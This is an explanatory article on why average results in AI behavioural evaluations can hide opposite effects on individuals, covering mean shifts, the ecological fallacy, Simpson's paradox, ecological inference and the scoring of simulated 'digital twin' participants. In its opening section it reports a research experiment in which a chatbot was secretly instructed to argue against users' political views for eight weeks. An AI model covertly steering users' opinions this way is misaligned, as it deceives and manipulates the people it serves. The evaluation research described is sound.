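# How average results in AI behavioural evaluations can hide opposite effects on individuals and subgroups

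## What an average shift measures in a behavioural evaluation

A behavioural evaluation measures what an AI system does, or how it affects the people who use it, through observable answers, choices or changes of view. To check models such as Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, for instance, Google DeepMind (2026) relies on experiments in which people talk with a model and then report what they believe. Academic researchers run similar experiments on political persuasion, and some also use language models, the systems behind chatbots, in place of human participants.

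Each question, topic, task or prompt in an evaluation is an *item*. A large evaluation can produce tens of thousands of answers, so researchers report averages. One of these is the *mean shift*, the average change in an answer or attitude across all participants, for one item or for all items together. A mean shift describes the group, and it can be zero even when individuals changed, because one person's rise cancels out another person's equal fall. An unchanged average therefore does not show that the AI moved no one. Assuming that it does is an easy mistake, related to what statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

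### Three claims that rest on averages

Evaluators sometimes conclude that an AI system has little or no effect on its users' views. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform and randomly divided 3,160 registered voters from three US states into groups. In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. After eight weeks, everyone rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale, and the researchers combined each person's ratings into one index. They scored movement towards the chatbot's side as positive, which meant more support among people who initially opposed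 basic income and less support among those who initially favoured it. A change measured this way, in a direction fixed for each person, is a *signed shift*.

The researchers then compared group averages among the 2,566 people who finished the last survey. The averages differed by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread), or about 0.05 of a point on the five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. "Little effect" in the title refers to this difference. A single openly persuasive conversation, which some of the ordinary-chatbot users had at the end, moved the average by 0.36.

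Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recorded influence differently. Their 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India rated a belief or preference from 0 to 100, either talked with a model or read static cards, then rated it again. The researchers turned each pair of ratings into a yes or a no. People who started neutral or on the side that the model or the cards favoured counted as a yes if their belief grew stronger. People who started on the other side counted as a yes if they crossed the midpoint. The published result is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a yes after talking with the model to the odds after reading the cards. These odds are still based on averages, since the proportion of yeses in each group is an average of ones and zeros. The coding also discards information. Under the researchers' definition of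 strengthening, a move from 60 to 61 counts the same as a move from 60 to 90, and a person who moves away from the model's side counts the same as one who doesn't move.

A different claim is that *simulated participants*, language models that answer as a described person would, respond as humans do. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) took an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw the headlines alone, and others saw them with an AI-generated credibility label. For every human rating, they gave a model the headline, any label and a short description of the person, and had it produce a single number. They ran the same statistical tests on both sets of ratings. They also sorted the ratings into 63 cells, each combining a headline, a political affiliation and a label, and in each cell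 subtracted the rating without the label from the rating with it. Nobody had rated headlines under both conditions, so each of the 63 differences in the human data is between two groups of people.

Across those cells, the changes in GPT-5.2's ratings correlated with the changes in human ratings at 0.86. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, reached 0.72, even though the label explained roughly 17% of the variation in its ratings and only about 0.3% of the variation in human ratings. Hoq and Weninger concluded that model answers are not interchangeable with human samples.

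Researchers in this field nevertheless often use agreement between averages as evidence. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how they check whether simulated and human experiments give effects in the same direction, whether both effects are statistically significant, and whether effect sizes correlate across studies. In the largest check of direction and significance it describes, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans. Some researchers compare a simulation with the particular person it imitates, which is a separate and harder test.

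The best-known source for claims that users prefer one model to another is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers side by side from two unnamed models chosen by the platform. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then votes for one of the answers, calls it a tie, or rejects both as bad. The votes feed a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, which gives each AI model one score, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The difference between two models' scores summarises which one tends to beat the other.

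Arena averages over votes rather than people, and visitors can vote as often as they like, so somebody who votes two hundred times supplies two hundred data points. The minimum that Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets before a model's rating goes on the leaderboard, 1,000 votes, also counts votes rather than voters. Voting is voluntary, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out, so the data come from people who chose both to visit and to vote. Arena does have one advantage over the persuasion and headline experiments, which is that the same person sees both answers. Each vote therefore directly records one person's preference on one prompt, and this individual information is lost only when the analyst pools the votes.

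### One person's effect and the average effect

Statistical notation makes it easier to see how effects on individuals differ from the average. Suppose a user rates their support for basic income on a scale from 0 to 100. Y(1) is the rating they would give after eight weeks with the persuading chatbot, and Y(0) is the rating they would give after eight weeks with the ordinary one. These are the person's *potential outcomes*, and the difference between them, Y(1) − Y(0), is the *individual effect*. If the person would answer 55 with the persuading chatbot and 60 with the ordinary one, the individual effect is −5.

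No researcher can observe that −5. The person spends the eight weeks with one chatbot or the other, so one of the two answers is always missing. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give this difficulty its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference, and explain that researchers turn to averages partly because of it. The *average treatment effect* is the average of the individual effects over everyone in the population:

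average treatment effect = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Experiments depend on the second equals sign, which holds because a difference between averages is always the average of the differences. A researcher who assigns people to the two chatbots at random gets a fair sample of the Y(1) answers from one group and a fair sample of the Y(0) answers from the other. As *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) explains, the difference between the two groups' averages is then an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect, even though the researcher has not observed any individual effect.

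A *subgroup effect* is the same average taken only over people who share a measured trait. Velez and colleagues estimated a signed effect of 0.057 standard deviations among people who had opposed basic income and 0.022 among people who had supported it. The estimate was 0.060 among participants who trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among those who did not, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p = 0.38). Subgroup effects describe individuals more closely than the overall figure does, but they are still averages, and people inside a subgroup can differ as much as people outside it.

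The mean shift can also differ from the average treatment effect. Suppose that bad news during the eight weeks lowers everyone's support for basic income by 3 points, and that the chatbot raises its users' support by 3. A survey of those users before and after would show a mean shift of zero. The average treatment effect would still be 3 points, which researchers could detect by comparing the users with a control group, where support would have fallen by 3 points.

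An evaluator needs to specify the *estimand*, the exact quantity to be estimated, including its population, comparison and direction. The figure of 0.034 is the average effect of giving someone's chatbot the hidden instruction, whether or not this led to a persuasive conversation. Basic income never came up for 40% of the people in that group. Velez and colleagues also estimated the average effect among people who had a persuasive conversation because of the instruction. They got 0.068, assuming that the instruction could work only through such conversations. The smaller figure is the right one for estimating what a company could achieve across its whole user base, and the larger for the effect of the conversations on the people who had them. Even the larger figure is far below the 0.36 from one open conversation.

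"The AI had no effect" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean no effect on average or no effect on anyone. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher fell out in 1935 in a dispute that involved these two hypotheses. Neyman was comparing crop varieties. *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (Sabbaghi and Rubin, 2014) quotes him as concerned with "whether on a larger field they are able to give equal or different yields". How each variety reacted to small differences in the soil did not matter to him. Fisher was testing whether the treatment changed the result on any plot. Oscar Kempthorne, writing in 1952, thought Fisher's hypothesis was better for researchers who want to discover that treatments work differently on different plots and to explain why.

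A treatment can have an average effect of zero and still affect individuals. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with an invented family of twenty, for whom a heart transplant has an average effect of exactly zero. Ten would die with the transplant and ten without it, but the transplant kills six people who would have lived and saves six who would have died.

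### Three populations with the same mean shift

An average shift in opinion can hide opposite effects on individuals. Suppose we knew every individual effect in three populations of ten people, which no real evaluator could. In population A, nobody's opinion moves. In population B, five people move up 10 points and five move down 10. In population C, nine people move up 2 points and one moves down 18. The average shift is zero in all three.

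| Summary of the ten individual effects | A: nobody moves | B: five up 10, five down 10 | C: nine up 2, one down 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Mean absolute change | 0 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Share moving down | 0% | 50% | 10% |

The mean is zero in every column. In population C, for example, nine people rise by 2 points each and one falls by 18, so the changes sum to zero. The standard deviation differs across the three populations. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which for population C is the square root of 360/10, or 6. The mean absolute change also differs, because it ignores the sign of each change, so rises and falls don't cancel.

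The standard deviation and the mean absolute change don't show the direction of the changes. If every change in population C were reversed, so that nine people fell by 2 and one rose by 18, the standard deviation would still be 6 and the mean absolute change would still be 3.6. Only the share of people moving down would change, from 10% to 90%. But that share counts a fall of 1 point the same as a fall of 18. All three summaries are highest for population B, yet the largest individual fall is in population C. If a fall means harm, an evaluator would also want to know the size of the largest falls.

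A non-zero average leaves the same uncertainty about individual effects. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) shows four sets of individual effects that all average 0.1. In one set, the effect is the same for everyone. In another, the effects vary but are never negative. In a third, they vary widely, with some positive and some negative. In the last, most people are unaffected and a few have a large effect. The paper also discusses a drug that raises survival by 25 percentage points. Out of 1,000 patients, it might save 250 and harm nobody, or save 350 and kill 100.

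An evaluator cannot simply add the missing rows of the table to a report, because they depend on individual effects. Suppose that in population B the five people who rise would have answered 45 without the AI, and the five who fall would have answered 55. With the AI, the 45s become 55s and the 55s become 45s, so there are five answers of each kind with or without it. An experiment that gave the AI to a random half of a very large population like this one, and asked everybody once, would find the same mean and spread in both halves. Hernán and Robins make the general point that a randomised trial can show whether a treatment changes the variance of the answers, but not how much the individual effects vary, because that depends on how each person's answer with the treatment relates to their answer without it.

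Asking people before the experiment as well as after would help a good deal, because we would see the answers of those who started at 45 rise. But people seldom give exactly the same answer twice, so a before-and-after change is not the same as the experiment's effect on that person. Even in population A, some answers would drift up and others down, and simply counting the answers that fell would put the share of people moving down well above zero. The data can often support a range for the number of people moved the wrong way.

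The average is still a good place to start. It is easy to estimate and, with enough people, fairly stable, whereas Gelman and colleagues note that under some reasonable assumptions, estimating how an effect differs between groups takes 16 times the sample. The average is also the right measure when the question is about a total. Velez and colleagues estimated that their stealth chatbot would shift a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the outcome of such a vote depends on how many ballots each side gets, whoever cast them.

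## What group averages can and cannot say about individuals

Political scientists have long had to work with group totals when they want to know about individuals. Officials publish how many votes each candidate won in a district, and the census gives the district's racial make-up, but the ballot is secret, so nobody can look up how the members of each racial group voted. Inferring facts about individuals from group data is called *ecological inference*, where "ecological" refers to people's surroundings, such as the county they live in. Someone who sees only one average per item in an AI evaluation has much the same problem as a political scientist with one total per district.

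### Robinson's correlations

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 US census to measure the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy, first across individuals and then across states and larger regions. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, against 3.1% of those born in the US, so the correlation was positive, at 0.118. But the correlation between each state's percentage of immigrants and its percentage of illiterates was −0.526. Across the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions, it was −0.619.

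Someone with only the state figures might have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the natives were unusually literate. Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues found in 2011 that Robinson had used some wrong state figures. The corrected correlation across states is −0.46, which still has the opposite sign from the correlation across people.

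In Robinson's other example, the correlation between race and illiteracy was positive at every level but larger for larger groups. It was 0.203 across people, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions. Robinson explained the gap by pointing out that the group figures leave out how many people were both Black and illiterate. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents in a population of 6.7 million. The correlation across divisions depends only on totals like these, while the correlation across people also depends on the overlap. The overlap was 4,000 people, but the totals would have been the same if it had been zero or 76,000.

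According to Kurz's *Individuals are not small groups, II* (2019), the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had made the same point in 1939, and the sociologist Hanan Selvin seems to have been the first to call the mistake the "ecological fallacy", in 1958. ReStore's *Further Readings*, from a British collection of material on research methods, describes the fallacy as applying to all aggregated data, so the groups do not have to be places. The correlation of 0.86 that Hoq and Weninger found between GPT-5.2's ratings and human ratings is an ecological correlation, because each of its 63 data points is a cell of a table, not a person.

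A single person can also be the "group" if the data cover many occasions. Kurz simulated 50 people typing on 50 occasions each, following an example by the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Across people on one occasion, faster typists made fewer mistakes, with a correlation of about −0.70, as expected if skilled typists are both quick and accurate. Within each person, the correlation was around +0.3, because people make more mistakes when they hurry. Similarly, finding that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users does not show that a given user becomes lonelier in weeks of heavier use.

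### Simpson's paradox and cancellation

People often confuse ecological correlation with Simpson's paradox and with the cancellation of opposite effects. Kurz calls the ecological fallacy something of a special case of Simpson's paradox, and Cho and Manski's *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (2008) also links the two. The three problems are mathematically related but need different remedies.

An ecological correlation misleads because the analyst has no data on individuals. Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, criticise a psychology article that reported a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across nations. In meta-analyses of individuals, however, more religious people tend to be more satisfied, which even careful analysis of the national figures alone could not have revealed.

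Simpson's paradox can occur even when the analyst has complete data on everybody. It is a reversal that appears when the analyst splits the data by a third variable. Suppose that 100 people use chatbot A and 100 use chatbot B, and that an evaluator records who becomes more reliant on it:

| Users who became more reliant | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
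| Adults | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Everyone | 18 of 100 (18%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Chatbot A has the higher rate of reliance among both adolescents and adults, but the lower rate overall, because most of its users are adults, who seldom become reliant on either chatbot. One way to make the comparison fair is to assign people to the chatbots at random, so that both have about the same mix of ages.

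Opposite effects can cancel out, as in population B above, where rises and falls of 10 points averaged to zero, even when the mix of users does not differ. Random assignment would not remove this cancellation, because zero is the correct average treatment effect. The evaluator has to examine more than the average, for instance by estimating the effect separately for people who start with different views.

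### Splitting a correlation into two parts

Evaluators who have individual answers can calculate how much of a correlation comes from differences between items and how much from differences between people answering the same item. Suppose two people discuss each of three topics with a chatbot, and a model predicts how far each person's opinion will shift. Each cell lists the two people's numbers in the same order, so on topic 1 the person who shifted by −2 had a predicted shift of 4.

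| Topic | Human shifts | Predicted shifts | Human mean | Predicted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, 6 | 4, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 10 | 7, 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6, 14 | 10, 8 | 10 | 9 |

The topic means lie on a straight line, so their correlation is exactly 1. Within each topic, though, the model ranks the two people in the wrong order, so the correlation is −1. If we pool all six people across topics, the correlation is about 0.29.

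These three numbers fit together through the *covariance*. To find it, we take each person's distance from the overall mean on both measures, multiply the two distances, and average the products. Each distance has two parts:

person's shift − overall mean = (person's shift − topic mean) + (topic mean − overall mean)

Multiplying the human distance by the predicted distance gives four products. Two of them combine a within-topic part with a between-topic part, and they disappear in the averaging because the distances from a topic's own mean always add up to zero. What remains is

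total covariance = covariance between topic means + average covariance within topics

with each topic weighted by its number of people. Here both overall means are 6. The human topic means are −4, 0 and 4 away from it, and the predicted topic means are −3, 0 and 3 away. The products are 12, 0 and 12, so the covariance between topics is their average, 8. Inside every topic, the human shifts are −4 and 4 from the topic mean while the predicted shifts are 1 and −1 from it. Every product is −4, so the covariance within topics is −4, and the total is 8 − 4 = 4.

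To turn this into a correlation, we divide by the two standard deviations, which are √26.67 for the human shifts and √7 for the predicted ones. The result is 4/13.66, or about 0.29. Robinson wrote the same split directly in terms of correlations. Differences between topics account for 40% of the variance in the human shifts and 85.7% of the variance in the predicted shifts, so

pooled correlation = √(0.400 × 0.857) × 1 + √(0.600 × 0.143) × (−1) = 0.586 − 0.293 = 0.293

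The correlation between topic means would still be 1 if the model had been right about the individuals. Swapping the two predictions on every topic leaves the means unchanged but raises the correlation within topics from −1 to 1 and the pooled correlation from 0.29 to 0.88.

Pooling the individual answers does not fully solve the problem, because the pooled correlation depends on which topics the evaluator picked. If the topic means had been twice as far apart and the errors about individuals had stayed the same, the pooled correlation would have been 0.73. An evaluator could raise the score by adding topics on which everybody shifts a lot and topics on which nobody does. The within-topic correlation is more relevant to a claim about individuals, and evaluators can report it alongside the correlation between topics.

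### Regrouping the items

The correlation between group averages also depends on how the groups are drawn. Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*, because moving the boundaries of areas on a map can change the result. In evaluations, the boundaries are between topics, and the test designer usually chooses them.

Suppose now that the six pairs of numbers are average shifts on six survey questions, instead of the shifts of six people. The correlation across the questions is still 0.29. To simplify the results, the evaluator merges the questions into three topics, and there is more than one way to do it:

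| Questions merged | Human means | Predicted means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4; 5 and 6 | 2, 6, 10 | 3, 6, 9 | 1 |
| 3 and 5; 1 and 6; 2 and 4 | 4, 6, 8 | 8.5, 6, 3.5 | −1 |

Neither the answers nor the predictions have changed. Such an extreme example is easy to build with only three groups, and real topics usually have some logic to them. Still, a question about petrol taxes could reasonably go under "climate" or "taxation", and a benchmark with a few broad topics may be sensitive to such choices.

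Correlations between groups also depend on how large the groups are. C. E. Gehlke and Katherine Biehl noticed in 1934 that correlations tend to rise as areas get larger, and both of Robinson's correlations are further from zero for divisions than for states. Robinson identified two opposing effects. Larger areas contain more varied people, which raises the correlation within areas and so lowers the correlation between them. But the areas also account for less of the total variation among individuals, which raises the correlation between areas, and this effect is normally stronger. Merging sixty questions into six topics can therefore make a simulation look more accurate even if its predictions are no better. A simple check is to calculate the correlation for single questions and again for a few sensible groupings.

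### What the totals rule out

Group totals limit what individuals can have done. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed this in 1953 with figures for working women in Chicago in 1940, which Cho and Manski reproduce. Of these women, 33,674 were in domestic service and 27,601 were nonwhite. Even if every nonwhite woman had been in domestic service, at least 6,073 white women must have been too. This puts the share of white women in domestic service between 1.6% and 8.8%, without any assumptions. For nonwhite women, the totals allow any share from 0% to 100%.

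The same method works for a chatbot's users. Suppose that 30% of them are adolescents and that 12% of all users become more reliant on the chatbot. What is the rate among adolescents? At most, all the newly reliant users are adolescents, and the rate is 12/30, or 40%. At least, none of them are, which is possible because adults make up 70% of users and could easily account for the whole 12%. The adolescent rate is therefore between 0% and 40%. In general, if a group is a share x of all users and a share y of all users show some outcome, then

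(y − (1 − x)) / x ≤ rate in the group ≤ y / x

where a lower limit below 0 becomes 0 and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. The adult rate in the example is between 0% and about 17%. The two rates have to fit together, since 0.3 times the adolescent rate plus 0.7 times the adult rate must equal 0.12. If 40% of adolescents become more reliant, then no adults do. If both rates are 12%, age makes no difference at all.

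Surveying more users would not narrow these limits. Even if the evaluator knew the 12% figure exactly, the adolescent rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Cho and Manski call this *partial identification*, meaning that the data restrict the answer to a range, however many people they cover. The range is narrower for a subgroup that makes up most of the users. If 90% of the users of a homework chatbot were adolescents and 12% of all its users became more reliant, the adolescent rate would be between 2.2% and 13.3%. Similar reasoning gives limits on how many people an experiment moved in each direction.

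### Goodman's regression and King's solution

To get a single number instead of a range, the analyst has to make an assumption. Leo Goodman described one in 1953, that members of a group behave the same way wherever they live. Cho and Manski illustrate it with two invented voting precincts. In the first, 150 Black and 350 white voters together cast 300 votes for the Democrat. In the second, 350 Black and 430 white voters cast 400. If Black voters support the Democrat at the same rate in both precincts, and white voters do too, there are two equations and two unknowns. The solution is about 19% support among Black voters and 78% among white voters.

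With many precincts, the analyst can use *Goodman's regression*, which fits a line through the results and extends it to an imaginary precinct where everyone belongs to one group. Goodman thought it could reveal individual behaviour only "in very special circumstances". To show how much the result depends on the assumption, the statistician David Freedman and colleagues proposed a rival in 1991, the *neighbourhood model*, in which voters of every race in a precinct support a candidate at the same rate. Under that model, the two precincts give about 54% support among Black voters and 55% among white voters. Both answers fit the totals perfectly, so we cannot use the totals to judge which assumption is better.

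In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, King (1997) presented a method that he said "works in practice". It combines Goodman's approach with the limits of Duncan and Davis. In each precinct, the two unknown rates must average out to the known total, so the possible pairs of rates form a line on a graph. King assumed that the true pairs from all the precincts cluster around a single peak, in a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. He used all the lines together to estimate where the peak is, then used the peak to estimate the most likely point on each line. King checked the method against several datasets with known answers, and accepted that no method could be precisely accurate every time.

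The book attracted a lot of attention. In his review, Douglas Rivers mentions a press release from the US National Science Foundation and stories in two newspapers, and calls King's claim bold. The method also drew serious criticism. Freedman and colleagues tried it on other data with known answers. *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2012), a reprint of their review, reports that the results were far from the truth and the diagnostic checks were unreliable. King's estimates resembled those from Goodman's regression, while the deliberately crude neighbourhood model did better. Cho and Manski also cite simulations in which King's model and an ordinary regression gave nearly identical estimates in most cases.

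Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, explain that the two methods would agree because both rely on the assumption that voting rates within each racial group are unrelated to the racial make-up of the precinct. King's version also uses the limits to rule out impossible answers, such as negative turnout, which can improve the estimates but does not make that assumption true. In an earlier comparison that they describe, King's estimates for single precincts were wrong by about 15 percentage points on average, against 68 for Goodman's regression.

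### When group data are enough

Some questions are about groups. If a government wants to know whether average trust in the news fell more in countries where a chatbot was widely available, country averages are the right data, although showing that the chatbot caused the fall would take more than a correlation. Robinson's warning may even have made researchers too wary of group data. Associations among individuals can be confounded too, so they are not inherently closer to the causal truth than associations among groups, but *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a belief in epidemiology that they are. Robinson objected to studies that used areas as a substitute for people, and he thought the aim of those studies was always to learn about people.

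Group data can still answer questions about individuals if the right assumption holds. Kuriwaki and McCartan use the 1968 presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace ran as a third-party candidate. Very few Black southerners voted for him; in one academic survey, 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had. In South Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes, and extending that trend to an all-Black county correctly suggests that Black voters did not support him. In neighbouring North Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace more votes, because white voters there supported him more strongly than white voters elsewhere. The same method therefore wrongly suggests that Black voters were among his main supporters.

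Kuriwaki and McCartan show that an analyst can correct for this by controlling for other differences between counties, provided that, among counties alike in those respects, racial make-up is unrelated to how each racial group votes. This condition is hard to meet in practice. Controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860 would make it more believable, but that share predicts the modern Black share so closely that little variation would be left to learn from.

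They also tested several methods on North Carolina's public voter file, which records the race and party of 5.1 million registered voters. The share registered as Democrats was 54 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. King's method estimated the gap at 72 points from precinct totals. A newer method that adjusts for education, income, age and other features of each precinct reduced the error by 6 points but still overestimated the gap.

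A weaker assumption can narrow the range without reducing it to one number. In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) studied Covid-19 vaccination in US counties. They assumed that any difference between Republicans and Democrats in the same county runs in the same direction as the difference between Republican and Democratic counties among members of the same party. This is plausible because local rules and social norms probably reinforce the views of the local majority, and records for about a million individuals supported it. Under this assumption, between 61% and 81% of Democrats and between 33% and 56% of Republicans were vaccinated. The range for the gap between the parties was about 67% narrower than with no assumption, and it excluded zero. In *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2020) took a similar approach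 that also gives ranges instead of single numbers, and collected 8,430 datasets with known answers to test it.

Most AI evaluators collect answers from one person at a time, so they can calculate the within-item correlation directly, as well as the rate among adolescents if they recorded people's ages. Outsiders who see only the published averages cannot do this, and regression will rarely help them. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that it works poorly for estimating how men and women vote, because nearly every district is about half women. Evaluations often have the same problem by design. If researchers assign people to items at random, each item has roughly the same share of adolescents, so comparing item averages cannot separate the adolescents' answers from everyone else's.

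## Simulated participants: matching the average answer without matching the person

Researchers who use a model to simulate survey participants often have the real participants' answers, so they can compare the simulated answers with each person's as well as with the average. They give the model a description called a *persona*, which can range from a few demographic facts to the transcript of a two-hour interview. Many researchers call a simulation based on detailed records about one real person a *digital twin*. They hope that a richer persona will make the answers more like that person's own, not just more like people's answers in general.

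### Three levels of agreement

Ahn, Mao and Lee (*Item-Mean Surrogates*, 2026) distinguish three levels of agreement between simulated and human answers. *Item-mean agreement* requires the average prediction for an item to equal the average human answer. *Distributional agreement* also requires the predictions to spread around that average as the human answers do. *Individual agreement* also requires each prediction to match the answer of the person being simulated.

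Suppose four people rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100, and a model predicts all four answers perfectly. If we then shuffle the predictions so that each goes to the wrong person, the mean and spread stay the same, but we can no longer tell from the predictions who supports the tax.

| | Human answers | Perfect predictions | Same predictions, shuffled | Item mean for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
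| Ana | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Ben | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Cara | 60 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Dan | 80 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0 | 30 | 20 |

The shuffled predictions have zero correlation with the human answers. Predicting 50 for everyone is no better at telling people apart and has no spread, yet its average error is lower (20 points against 30). An evaluator who looked only at average error would prefer it to the shuffled predictions, which reproduce the full range of opinion.

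Predictions can also rank people correctly but understate how much their answers differ. Predictions of 44, 48, 52 and 56 would put the four people in the right order, with a correlation of 1, but would have only a fifth of the spread of the human answers. Researchers therefore need to test each level separately.

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that present simulated participants favourably. Of these, 35 tested only averages or other group-level results, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each person's own answers to several questions. All six averaged an error or agreement score over the answers, and none checked whether predicting the average answer to each question for everyone would have scored as well. The count leaves out 16 papers that criticise simulation, so it describes only the evidence in favour. The review also defined individual agreement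 strictly. For example, a paper that compared only one answer per person did not count among the six.

### Accuracy and correlation in the digital-twin mega-study

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Peng, Gui and colleagues tested how closely digital twins' answers matched those of the individuals they simulated. They used twins of 1,784 Americans, each made from that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

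The researchers scored the twins in two ways. *Accuracy* is 1 minus the distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The researchers also calculated the *correlation* between the twins' answers and the people's answers for each outcome, then averaged these correlations.

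| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random guesses, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% sounds good until we see that random guessing gets 63% and a model with no information about the person gets 73%. The full record made no detectable difference to accuracy compared with demographics alone. It did raise the correlation, although 0.2 is still weak. (The correlation with no personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, which the model could respond to.)

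The two scores differ because accuracy depends on how far each twin's answer is from the person's, while correlation depends on the answers' relative positions. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are 1 point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. In the real data on that question, the full record similarly raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

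Scoring by accuracy also favours giving the most common answer. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) prove this for multiple-choice questions in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. Suppose a share *p*ᵢ of people hold opinion *i*, and a model that knows nothing else about a person gives that opinion with probability *q*ᵢ. The chance of a match is the sum of *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. It is highest when the model always gives the most common answer, and it then equals the share of people who hold that opinion. If 60% of people support a policy, always answering "support" is right 60% of the time, whereas answering "support" 60% of the time and "oppose" 40% of the time is right only 52% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that training models to predict well may push them towards the most common answer, which would explain why simulated opinions vary too little.

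Some correlations have the same weakness as accuracy. One example is the correlation between a twin's answers and its person's answers across many questions. Nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others, so a twin can score well by predicting each question's average answer, without matching what is distinctive about the person. In the mega-study data, Ahn and colleagues found that this correlation averaged 0.350. The average answers of all the other participants correlated more strongly with the person's answers, at 0.415.

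The choice of score can even reverse the conclusion about a set of twins. Olivier Toubia and colleagues, who collected the 500 earlier answers, reported that their twins matched people's answers almost as well as people matched their own answers when asked the same questions again. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of that test, the twins reached 89.0% of the human retest accuracy, but predicting the item mean for everyone would have reached 92.6%.

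### Removing the item mean

To find out how well a model distinguishes people, Ahn and colleagues subtract the average human answer to each item from both the human answers and the predictions. They first convert all answers to a scale from 0 to 100. Then

human deviation = person's answer − average human answer to the item

predicted deviation = prediction for that person − average human answer to the item

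de-meaned R² = (correlation between the two deviations, over all pairs of person and item)²

Perfect predictions score 100%, and the shuffled predictions in the carbon tax example score 0%. Predicting the item mean for everyone explains none of the differences between people, because every predicted deviation is zero. Predictions that consistently reversed each person's deviation from the mean would also score well, because squaring the correlation removes its minus sign, so an evaluator should check the sign first.

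Ahn and colleagues applied this measure to four public datasets, using predictions from the models that the original researchers had built or released. The datasets were the mega-study, Toubia and colleagues' earlier survey Twin-2K-500, four questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. They scored the SocSci210 model on the 40 experiments it had not been trained on.

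| Dataset and model | De-meaned R² | People and items behind that figure | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study, GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 1,728 people, 133 items | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% | 2,057 people, 49 items | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 10.8% | 4,256 people, 4 items | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 1.8% | 55,751 people, 556 items | 71.4 | 73.3 |

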